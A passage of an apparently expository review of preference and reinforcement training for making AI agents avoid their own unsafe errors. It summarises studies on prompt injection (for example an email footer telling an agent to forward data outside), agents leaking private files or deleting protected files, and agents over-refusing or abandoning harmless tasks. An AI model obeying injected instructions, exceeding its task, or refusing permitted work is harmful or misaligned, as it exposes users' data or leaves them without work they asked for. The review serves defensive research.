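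They also build a pair for the next state, after the mistake. In the rejected response, the agent carries on as if nothing had happened, while in the chosen one it notices the unexpected screen and plans a way back. An expert's states can't teach this kind of recovery. The email assistant, for example, could see the list of private files, recognise that the user asked only for a summary, and go back to the message.

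DPO on these pairs raised the success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, by 3.2 percentage points for a 32B model and 3.0 points for a 72B model. Xue and colleagues did not report results for the two kinds of pair separately or compare the pairs with whole trajectories. Based on more than a thousand experiments, they insist on strictly on-policy data, although their own chosen responses come partly from other models. They suspect that off-policy data pushes the model's weights in a direction that is hard to reverse.

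Two attempts at the same task often diverge before the decisive step. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of web agents, locates that step using the last state that a successful and a failed attempt share, so it ignores detours that rejoin the successful route. Some agents stopped before they had enough evidence, while others kept browsing when they should have finished. For most agents, the first wrong step was typically opening the wrong item's page, but the share of first wrong steps of this kind ranged from 33% to 79%. Pairs built around one agent's decisive steps may therefore miss another's, which is a further reason to start from the failures of the agent being trained.

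In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) searches for similar states instead of identical ones. The agent is a 9B model for customer service. Two states match if they concern the same customer or booking and the same goal, and if the information gathered so far overlaps by at least 40%. If no states match, Tang compares the two attempts message by message until they differ. Tang then uses the benchmark's notes on correct actions to remove pairs in which the successful attempt had already made a mistake or the rejected action was correct.

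That screening removed 57% of the candidate pairs in retail, 26% in airline tasks and 12% to 14% in the other two domains. The removed pairs would have been misleading, even though each contrasted a success with a failure. Loose matching can also mislead, because two states can share a customer and a goal but differ in whether the agent has confirmed the customer's identity, and a refund might be right in only one of them. When Tang matches states this way, the rejected action also moves into the successful attempt's history, where the agent might never have chosen it.

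*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a web agent, describes a stricter rule. A passing and a failing action are paired only if the web address, the page's contents and the goal are the same. This should give fewer false matches but also fewer pairs. The agent's earlier actions can still differ within a pair.

Tang ended up with 161 pairs. DPO raised the average reward over 375 tasks from 0.338 to 0.355. Airline tasks improved from 0.667 to 0.713 and retail tasks from 0.289 to 0.319. The pairs came from attempts at the same 375 tasks, and Tang also used those tasks to pick the best of 16 training settings, so the small gain is weak evidence that DPO would help on new tasks.

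The agent's instructions are also part of the state. Tang trained an earlier version without the planning guide that the agent read when deployed, and its reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296.

### Mistakes without a single decision

Some failures have no single decisive step. In Tang's telecom tasks, about half the attempts ran out of steps while the agent was still looking things up. Any one of those lookups could have been reasonable, and DPO on single decisions barely changed the result.

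Unsafe behaviour can also build up over several steps. An assistant might copy a private price into a draft, which is harmless, and later send the draft to a supplier because the user asked for a reply. A same-state pair at the sending step can work if the history shows where the price came from. In *SafeBranch*, 390 of the 743 candidate pairs involved a hazard that could be understood only from an earlier action or state. The agent's new action avoided the hazard in 255 of those pairs (65%).

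Gao, Sun and colleagues argue in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) that scores for single decisions are also noisy, because methods such as Xiong and colleagues' estimate each score from only a few completed attempts. Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 40%. With five attempts after each, the worse action would score higher 17% of the time and tie 20% of the time. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing the final results of whole trajectories.

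Gao and colleagues therefore add pairs of intermediate length. GPT-4o divides an expert trajectory into subtasks, such as fetching an apple from the fridge, and the agent starts each one from the same state as the expert and takes the same number of steps. Training combines these pairs with single-step and whole-trajectory pairs, beginning with short subtasks and obvious differences. The combination outperformed earlier methods on three agent benchmarks. The agent takes its first action in a subtask from the expert's state, but takes later ones from states it reached itself. Longer subtasks therefore include more of the states that Agentic-DPO misses, but after the first action, DPO again compares actions from different states.

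## What happens when training pushes down an unlikely trajectory

In the four-action example, rejecting a scripted forwarding call that the assistant would hardly ever make had almost no effect except to raise the probability of the safe action. But that example gave each action its own logit and compared them all in one state. An unrealistic rejected trajectory can do harm in a language model, where outputs share parameters and two trajectories usually pass through different states.

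### How one update changes other outputs

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of a single update into three factors. If a model trains on input $x_u$ with learning rate $\eta$, its log-probabilities on another input $x_o$ change by roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u).$$

$G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on $x_u$. $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. $K$ measures how much the logits on the two inputs depend on the same parameters, so it is large for inputs that the model treats as similar. For example, a network trained to label a handwritten 4 correctly also becomes slightly more likely to label a 9 as a 4.

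The same thing happened when they trained language models with DPO. Rewordings of the rejected responses became less probable too, although the training data contained none of them. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one update on a single pair made the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and barely affected unrelated responses. When many pairs shared an update, each pair also affected related responses in the others.

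DPO doesn't prevent such side effects, because its loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on a public dataset of human preferences. The log-probability of the rejected responses fell by 26.35 on average, and that of the chosen responses fell by 11.90. The margin widened by 14.45, so the loss improved, even though a typical chosen response had become over 100,000 times less probable.

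### The squeezing effect

If both responses become less probable, something else must become more probable. Ren and Sutherland found that much of the probability moves to whatever output was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. When an update only pushes down one output of a softmax, the logit of every other output rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most.

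Suppose a scripted rejected trajectory opens the private folder and forwards the files, while the chosen trajectory never opens the folder. The pair then includes a rejected action for the state where the folder is open, but no chosen action for that state. The table uses the same action probabilities for this state as the four-action example, and shows one update of size 1 that pushes down a single action.

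| Action once the folder is open | Before | After lowering the scripted call | After lowering the assistant's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and write the summary | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Paste a private file (own error) | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Scripted forwarding call | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Anything else | 0.099 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Training against the scripted call makes the assistant *more* likely to paste a file. The call had almost no probability to lose, so the added probability comes from the summary and the other harmless actions. After three such updates, the assistant would paste a file 86% of the time. If stopping had been its most likely action, the same updates would have made it stop more often. Squeezing is therefore most dangerous in states where the agent usually goes wrong.

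Ren and Sutherland prove that when this kind of update pushes down an output, that output always loses probability and the most likely of the others always gains. The effect tends to be stronger when the output pushed down is less likely and when the model concentrates its probability on fewer outputs. In a toy problem with 50 classes, they pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001. The most likely class gained, while even the next most likely classes lost heavily. When they pushed down the most likely class instead, the probability moved to the next most likely classes.

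Ren and Sutherland's proof leaves out the chosen output. If the chosen and rejected outputs follow the same history, the update that raises one cancels the side effects of the update that lowers the other, which is why the four-action example showed no harm. They expect squeezing to dominate when the histories differ. The histories differ through most of a whole-trajectory pair, and even within a single reply once the two texts have diverged.

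The main experiments used Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from each of two chat datasets. Other models or people had written the responses. During DPO, the log-probability of every tracked type of response eventually fell. But the total log-probability of the most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The log-probabilities of other responses fell faster when the model had gone through more SFT beforehand. That is a reason for caution with agents, which usually start from SFT on expert trajectories.

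Ren and Sutherland did not test on-policy DPO in these experiments, but in one comparison they changed how likely the rejected responses were without changing their text. They first fine-tuned a Qwen model on both the chosen and rejected responses, then ran DPO as usual. Before DPO, this model won about 47% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned only on the chosen responses. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. This supports the view that how likely a rejected response is matters more than who wrote it, although the extra fine-tuning may have helped in other ways.

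The extra fine-tuning is a poor remedy for unsafe errors because it would first train the assistant to forward files. It also failed in Mouiche and Bahi's tests, where the chosen responses lost 12.20 with it and 11.90 without it.

An agent's own error can become unlikely during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that DPO steadily lowers the probability of the rejected response, so squeezing grows stronger late in training. DPO gives less weight to pairs it has already separated, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that read images and text, argues that this is often too weak to prevent squeezing when the rejected answer was easy to dismiss from the start. This gives developers another reason to refresh rejected trajectories, or at least to stop a round early.

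### When the chosen and rejected items are too similar

An agent's own failures carry the opposite risk, because they can closely resemble its successes. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" for any case in which the preference loss falls but the chosen responses become less probable on average. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

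"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" shows that preference training can make the preferred answer less likely, even with one prompt and one-word answers. Training the model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose the most.

This happens because an update follows only the *difference* between the chosen and rejected answers, so the features they share cancel out. Suppose the email assistant can write a short summary, write a long summary, or forward the private files and reply "Done". Both summaries are safe, and training prefers the short one to the long one.

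| Action | Safety | Brevity | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary (chosen) | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Long summary (rejected) | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Forward the files and write "Done" | −1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

The two summaries are equally safe and differ only in brevity, so training on them favors brief actions. The briefest action is the unsafe one, forwarding the files. An update of size 2 raises its logit by 4 and the short summary's by only 2. The margin between the two summaries improves as intended, but the assistant now forwards the files more than half the time.

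Razin and colleagues saw something similar when they trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model itself and preferred a refusal to an answer that complied. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, they used a small reward model to choose the preferred one. The models were already fairly safe, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. On the training requests, DPO lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates fell similarly on new requests.

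Both responses came from the model that DPO then trained, so on-policy sampling did not protect it. DPO on human-labelled responses from a variety of other models caused neither displacement nor a loss of safety. This shows that a clear difference in the relevant behaviour can matter more than on-policy sampling. It doesn't show that off-policy responses are safer in general, because the pairs may have differed in contrast and label quality as well as in source.

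Yu's experiment on injected instructions may contain a milder case. Violations rose slightly when the chosen and rejected attempts both followed the security policy, though that could be chance.

To find risky pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of each response. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the totals for the chosen and rejected responses, their similarity score is

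$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

The experiments compared models trained on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed from group to group. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these changes. Two trajectories can therefore use quite different words and still be too similar for DPO to raise the probability of the chosen one.

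This complicates the case for comparing single decisions. A same-state pair removes many irrelevant differences, but the two actions may then differ in only one argument of a tool call. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) avoided DPO because its pairs differed by a single phrase. It instead used APO-zero, a loss that raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one separately.

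### Search agents trained on their own failures

In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), Deng, Li and colleagues found both risks in agents that answer questions with a search engine. They trained the agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at each question, reinforces those that score above the group's average and penalises the rest. Like DPO, GRPO lowers the probability of failed attempts, but it keeps collecting new attempts during training.

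Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters repeatedly collapsed when trained this way. In one run, the probability of correct trajectories stayed flat at first, even as rewards rose. It declined slowly from about step 60 and sharply after step 120, and the reward fell soon afterwards. The researchers also applied single updates to copies of the model at different points in training. Around steps 120 to 140, a single update lowered the probability of the correct trajectories for more than half of the questions that had both correct and incorrect ones.

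One theory predicts that penalising a failed attempt can lower the probability of a correct one when the failed attempt is unlikely and its internal representation resembles that of the correct attempt. Search agents' failed attempts often meet both conditions. By training step 140, about 60% of wrong attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt, so penalising the whole attempt also penalised a good search. The agents also assigned lower probability to their own actions as search results accumulated in the history, so even an action sampled from the current policy can be unlikely enough to cause this problem.

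Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies whenever an action in a successful attempt loses probability, and only to the tokens responsible. With the penalty, training no longer collapsed, and average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 35.0% to 48.0% for the base 7-billion-parameter model and from 39.6% to 48.3% for the instruction-tuned version. The lower figures come from earlier research that reported the best version before collapse, so the gain is not just due to comparison with a collapsed model. The result shows that this problem can occur when agents train on their own failures, but GRPO differs enough from DPO that the effect may not be the same size in DPO.

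### Negative examples that go stale

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why failures that were on-policy when sampled can become destructive later. REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement learning method that raises the log-probability of good trajectories and lowers that of bad ones. On a fixed dataset sampled from an earlier policy $\mu$, with rewards of +1 and −1, it maximises

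$$\sum_{\text{good } \tau} \mu(\tau) \log \pi(\tau) - \sum_{\text{bad } \tau} \mu(\tau) \log \pi(\tau).$$

The second sum has no limit, so training can always improve the total by making a bad trajectory less probable, long after the model has stopped producing it. Sampling fresh trajectories from the current model avoids this, because trajectories the model no longer produces drop out of the data.

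TOPR keeps the full weight of good trajectories but multiplies the weight of each bad one by $\pi(\tau)/\mu(\tau)$, capped at 1. If the email assistant forwarded files in 20% of attempts when developers collected the data and now does so in 0.2%, that failure gets a weight of 0.01.

The researchers sampled 16 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from Llama 3 8B, then trained on them once without collecting more. REINFORCE improved at first, then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions lacked a readable final answer. PPO soon stopped improving as the policy moved away from the samples. DPO did better than both but finished well below TOPR.

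DPO probably performed better than REINFORCE because of how it weights pairs, but Le Roux and colleagues note that good trajectories can still lose probability. Their comparison used mathematics problems and stale samples from the same model. It did not cover agents or another model's failures.

Training only on correct solutions was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than TOPR. The best results came when correct solutions carried about 10% to 20% of the total weight.

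Some developers of large models now leave out failed attempts that have become too off-policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open model trained partly on agent tasks, describes skipping a failed attempt if its average log-probability per token has fallen too far since it was sampled. The developers reason that a model learns most from its own mistakes and that very off-policy failures can mislead it. They say the rule made some training runs more stable but give no figures.

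Later research suggests that this rule is too narrow because stale successes can also do damage. *CARM* (2026) used a similar check on Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 75.6% on three years of the AIME mathematics contest when both failures and successes were screened, compared with 60.3% when only failures were. On a programming benchmark, the scores were 50.6% and 42.2%.

Averaging the log-ratios can also hide important changes. If one token has become twice as probable and another half as probable, their log-ratios cancel and the attempt looks fresh. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trained models to write code for graphics processors, therefore measured the size of each change regardless of direction.

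### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen item, which directly opposes any fall in its probability. This term proved essential to Agentic-DPO. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, it prevented the drop in safety but raised refusal rates less than removing the risky pairs did. The SFT term also makes the agent imitate the chosen trajectories more closely, including their style and any mistakes.

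DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), intervenes only when the chosen item has become less probable than under the reference policy. It changes the margin to

$$m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} - \lambda \max\left(0, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_\theta(y^+)}\right)\right],$$

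where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Consider a pair with the average changes that Mouiche and Bahi measured, and take $\beta = 0.1$. Ordinary DPO would see a margin of about 1.4 and give the pair a weight of 0.19. With $\lambda = 5$, the margin becomes −4.5 and the weight 0.99, so the pair keeps affecting training until the chosen response recovers. The penalty protects only that response, though. Other good responses can still lose probability, and developers have another setting to tune.

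Other methods weaken the push against the rejected item. *MaPPO* (2025) does so using prior knowledge about the responses. Mouiche and Bahi instead multiply the rejected item's log-ratio by a gate, which is close to 1 for likely responses and close to 0 for unlikely ones. In their main version, the gate is

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric average of the rejected response's token probabilities. An average of 0.30 leaves the push intact, while an average of 0.05 reduces the gate to 0.08.

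The table compares this gate with several alternatives on Pythia-410M. IPO trains towards a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets, and DPO-Shift weakens the push against every rejected response on the same schedule. All figures are changes in log-probability.

| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
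| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| DPO with the gate | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The gate nearly eliminates the damage to unrelated responses, but also makes the margin about 40% smaller. Cal-DPO achieves much of the same benefit without measuring how likely each rejected response is. These results come from a very small chat model, and a gate based on probability does not address pairs that are too similar. Neither does IPO, since Razin and colleagues also found displacement with it.

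Developers can also remove bad pairs before training. Razin and colleagues prevented the loss of safety by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that, refusal rates fell again. Discarding at least 85% of the data is practical when a chat model can generate more in minutes, but much less so when an agent needs many tool calls to produce each failed trajectory.

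Filtering or reweighting by probability also creates a safety problem, because a rare disaster and an irrelevant scripted error can be equally unlikely. If a script always writes the same forwarding call, then $\mu = 1$, and TOPR's rule would weight the call by the assistant's own probability of making it, 0.001. At that weight, an example that might have harmed training instead teaches the assistant almost nothing, even if the call would expose an entire folder.

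Averaging over tokens can instead make an unlikely call look likely. If the call is 20 tokens long with a total probability of 0.001, the geometric average is about 0.71, so Mouiche and Bahi's gate would treat it as a likely response. The gate would let through a rare decision in familiar wording but might not let through a common decision in another model's format. Developers who want to train against a rare but severe error can instead pair it with a clearly different safe action in the same state. The side effects of the two updates then largely cancel, and adding an SFT term protects the safe action.

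## Whether agents stop making their own unsafe errors

Training can lower an agent's measured rate of unsafe behaviour without correcting some of its old errors. To find out whether those errors remain, developers have to check what the agent now does in the situations where it used to make them.

### Three tests of success

Training succeeds only if the agent repeats its earlier errors less often on tasks it has not seen, does not replace them with new ones, and still does useful work. The table shows four possible results for the email assistant on new tasks whose messages contain an injected instruction. All four have the same average attack rate.

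| Share of attempts | Before training | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards files | 20% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Pastes a file into a reply | 10% | 14% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Deletes the inbox | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| All successful attacks | 30% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Writes the summary | 90% | 90% | 90% | 40% | 90% |

Only Agent D meets all three conditions. Agent A pastes files more often than before, Agent B has started deleting inboxes, and Agent C has become safer by abandoning more than half of its tasks.

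An attack rate also leaves out harm that no attacker caused. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pursue an ordinary goal too hard, for example by trying to delete protected files to finish a clean-up. In simulated tool-use tasks, a GPT-4 judge found such behaviour in 22% to 33% of runs by four models without safeguards.

To measure whether preference training stops an agent from repeating its errors, the trained agent's results need to be compared with new attempts by the agent from before training, not with its earlier failures. Suppose the agent leaks a file in 10% of attempts at every task before training, and developers collect the tasks on which it leaked. If they run the same agent on those tasks again, it will avoid the leak 90% of the time without any further training.

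### How many attempts a rare error takes

If an agent behaves unsafely with probability $p$ in each independent attempt, the chance of seeing at least one unsafe attempt in $n$ is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, developers need

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If an agent acts unsafely in one attempt out of 1,000, it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 100,000 to collect 100 failures for preference pairs.

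Showing that training reduced a rare error takes many attempts. If the true rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, developers need about 47,000 attempts by each version of the agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they see no failures in 3,000 attempts after training, the rate could still be close to one in 1,000.

The attempts also have to cover many different tasks. An average failure rate of one in 1,000 might mean that the agent fails 10% of the time on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. If developers run 100 randomly chosen tasks 30 times each, there is a 37% chance that none of those tasks can trigger the error. If they run 3,000 different tasks once each, the chance of seeing no failure is 5%.

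Some errors are even rarer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some requests produced a harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples. OpenAI tests models on prompts that resemble real use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method also becomes imprecise when events are rare enough.

Forecasting can partly replace sampling. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful behaviour. The highest probability they observe rises predictably with the number of queries, so they can forecast risks for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. Developers can learn from such a forecast that an agent will probably leak files after release, but preference training requires examples of the leaks themselves.

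### Finding failures sooner

Developers can make failures more common by placing the agent in an environment full of attacks. This works well for weak agents. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) reports that an untrained Qwen3-8B followed the injected instruction in 81% of *AgentDojo* attacks. The agent chooses its own actions in such an environment, but the states may differ from those it meets in ordinary use. Test attacks often follow a template. One benchmark's template says that the agent "must strictly adhere" to the injected instruction and names the tool to use. An agent might learn to spot that wording and still obey an attacker who writes like a colleague. An environment full of attacks also produces few examples of the harm that Wan and colleagues describe.

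A special prompt keeps the ordinary task but changes how the agent behaves in it. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, measured how far the resulting failures differ from the real ones. If $p(y)$ is the model's probability of writing response $y$, and $S$ is the set of responses that show the unwanted behaviour, the failures that the model would eventually produce by itself follow the distribution

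$$p_S(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \in S]}{p(S)}.$$

If the email assistant forwards files in eight attempts out of 10,000 and pastes them in two, 80% of these unsafe errors are forwarding and 20% are pasting. A prompt that produces only forwarding calls would miss the pasting errors. Even a prompt that produces both in the right proportions might word the calls in ways the assistant never would.

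Xun and colleagues sampled 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, to estimate the true distribution. They looked for behaviours that a program can recognise, such as profanity or a switch into Chinese, with probabilities from one in 100,000 to about one in ten. Special prompts produced failures with few model calls, but those failures stopped becoming more realistic after about 100,000 calls. Fine-tuning on genuine failures gave more realistic results than prompting only after about a million calls, most of which were used to find the genuine failures. None of the methods tested produced realistic failures with few model calls.

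In one comparison, the KL divergence between real failures and failures produced with a special prompt was about 25, so the prompted model gave a typical real failure a probability about 70 billion times too low. Over a 50-token response, that is only about 40% too low per token. Much of the gap could therefore come from small differences in wording, which may matter less than whether the prompted agent makes the same decision.

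Xun and colleagues also partly remedied the problem by using the special prompt only for the start of a response and letting the ordinary model finish it. Developers of the email assistant could prompt it to open the private folder, then remove the prompt and record what it does next from that unusual state.

Scripting errors takes the fewest resources, and developers can make the scripted errors resemble an agent's real ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether this resemblance is enough to teach models to correct their own errors. They trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. One fifth of the worked solutions contained scripted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. The loss excluded the errors themselves so that the models would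 learn to notice and correct errors without learning to make them.

The scripted errors were realistic. In multiplication, a set of 10,000 scripted errors per case included an exact copy of the model's real error at least 95% of the time. But the trained models noticed far fewer errors when those errors came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Scripted errors noticed | Model's own errors noticed |
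|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Even in the first row, the share of errors that the model corrected fell from 99% to 40%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to context. A script puts errors in random places, while a model makes them at confusing steps, where it is probably also less able to detect them. A script might likewise insert a forwarding call after any message, while the real assistant forwards files only when the message seems to come from the user's manager. The scripted call would then be identical to the real one but would occur in the wrong states.

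This is good evidence that developers should test on an agent's real errors even if they train on scripted ones. It is weaker evidence about preference pairs, because Wu and colleagues used SFT to teach correction and did not train the models to reject errors. They also checked the scripts' realism only in multiplication, so the largest drop, in Sudoku, could partly reflect less realistic scripts.

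### Repairing the agent's own failures

FATE, a method from Yin and colleagues, turns the agent's own failures into examples of safe behaviour without using scripts. It repeats the following steps, normally for two rounds.

1. The current agent attempts a set of development tasks. Programs called verifiers score each trajectory from 0 to 1 for security, task completion, avoiding needless refusals and valid tool use.
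2. For each failure, the same agent reads the task, its failed trajectory and the verifiers' feedback, then writes eight possible repairs.
3. The researchers run each repair from the original starting point and score it again.
4. They discard repairs that score too low on task completion, needless refusals or tool use. They also discard any repair that another one equals or beats on every score and beats outright on at least one.
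5. They fine-tune the agent on the best remaining repairs. They then use reinforcement learning similar to GRPO on groups of new repairs that the agent writes.

In one example, the user asks the agent to find an email from a travel coordinator and copy the flight's arrival time into a note. The email's footer contains an instruction to forward the note to an outside address. The agent prepares the forwarding message and never updates the note, so it scores 0 for security and 0.25 for task completion. In the selected repair, the agent copies the arrival time and sends nothing.

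The minimum scores matter because an agent can easily be safe by refusing the task. Under the researchers' weights for tasks under attack, a flat refusal has a weighted score of 0.55, compared with 0.31 for the original failure, but its task completion score is far below the required 0.60. Security has no minimum score, so if all eight repairs finish the task but still leak something, one of them could in principle become a training example, although the check on tool use would probably catch many such cases.

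The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on tasks not used in training. The attacks come from *AgentDojo*, and the harmful requests come from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which users ask agents to help with things such as fraud.

| Version | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Harmful requests obeyed | Harmful requests properly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% | 15.6% |
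| SFT on the failures themselves | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% | 12.5% |
| Own repairs, unfiltered | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| Own repairs, chosen only for security | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% | 70.3% |
| A stronger model's repairs | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% | 73.4% |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% | 81.2% |

The attack rate alone is not enough to compare the methods. When repairs were chosen only for security, the attack rate differed from FATE's by just 1.2 points, but FATE's agent had a task completion rate over ten points higher.

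When there was no attack, success on ordinary tasks rose from 74.2% to 83.6%, while needless refusals fell from 10.4% to 8.2% and invalid actions from 6.1% to 3.6%. FATE therefore did not make the agent safer by making it refuse more or use its tools badly. It may still have introduced other new errors, because the researchers did not sort unsafe actions by type before and after training. Attack success fell by a similar amount in all five task categories, including a drop from 84.0% to 56.2% for email. But those categories describe the tasks, so we can't tell from them whether one kind of leak replaced another.

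The evidence on unseen tasks is encouraging but incomplete. *AgentDojo* has only 27 injected goals, so a new user task may well contain an attack that was used in training. More than half of the attacks also still worked. Even against the largest model tested, Qwen3-32B, 38.4% succeeded, down from 68.4%.

The paper's main claim overstates FATE's improvement over existing methods. The paper presents a 33.5% reduction in attack success as a comparison with strong baselines, but the reduction, from 81.2% to 54.0%, is relative to the untrained agent. With the best runtime defence, which filters the tools available to the untrained agent, 55.2% of attacks succeeded, so FATE's advantage was 1.2 percentage points. FATE had a larger advantage in completing tasks under attack, with a completion rate of 39.2%, compared with 31.2% for the tool filter and 34.8% for a program that detects injections.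 The 82.6% reduction in harmful compliance is also relative to the untrained agent. The reduction was 56% relative to the best prompting method, in which the agent writes notes on its earlier failures.

FATE puts each failure in the prompt for a repair and computes the fine-tuning loss only on the repair, whereas DPO would use the failure as the rejected response. The reinforcement learning stage makes poor repairs less probable but never directly penalises the original failure. During training, the agent sees its failed attempt and the verifiers' comments, but it has neither when it starts a new task. Learning to repair errors evidently helped it avoid them too. The training might have helped more without those cues, since the agents in *SafeBranch* did better when the researchers deleted the critic's advice before training.

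Yin and colleagues come closest to comparing sources in the row with a stronger model's repairs, where the failures still came from the agent and only the source of the repairs changed. The agent's own repairs gave slightly better results on every measure, whereas Li and colleagues' search agent learned more from an expert's good actions than from its own. But the difference in attack success was only 2.8 points, and the researchers don't report how much results varied between runs for this comparison. They also don't say whether the stronger model's repairs were used in both training stages. When they trained on the agent's own repairs without reinforcement learning, 57.2% of attacks succeeded, almost the same as with the stronger model's repairs. The reinforcement learning stage could therefore explain the gap as easily as the source of the repairs.

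Testing whether it matters which model produced the failures would require giving the agent another model's failed trajectories to repair and keeping everything else the same.

### Comparing the agent's own attempts

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a training method that lowers the probability of the agent's own unsafe attempts. MOSAIC lets the agent write out a safety check before it acts and gives it a tool for refusing. The current agent makes four attempts at each training task, so both the preferred and the rejected trajectories are fresh samples from the agent. GPT-4o compares every pair of attempts, and an attempt earns 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie. These points count toward the rewards used in GRPO.

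The researchers trained the agents on tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, which mixes harmless requests, harmful requests and injected instructions, and tested them on other benchmarks. The table shows the rates before and after training.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the user's prompt that succeeded | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% |
| Attacks in tool results that succeeded | 40% → 33% | 46% → 43% | 28% → 39% |
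| Harmless requests refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% |

Before training, Phi-4's main problem was refusing too much. Training largely corrected this, but the model then followed more injected instructions. Averaged over the three models, attacks in tool results succeeded 38% of the time both before and after training, because two models improved and the third got clearly worse.

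Another weakness is that the trained agents rarely ignored an injected instruction and finished the user's task. When the attack was in the user's prompt, the attack success rate and the refusal rate add up to 100% for all three models, so the agents almost always either obeyed the attacker or stopped work. When the attack came in a tool result, at most 6% to 15% of attempts could have ended with the agent ignoring the attack and finishing the task. An email assistant trained like this might protect the private files but fail to summarise any message that contains an attack.

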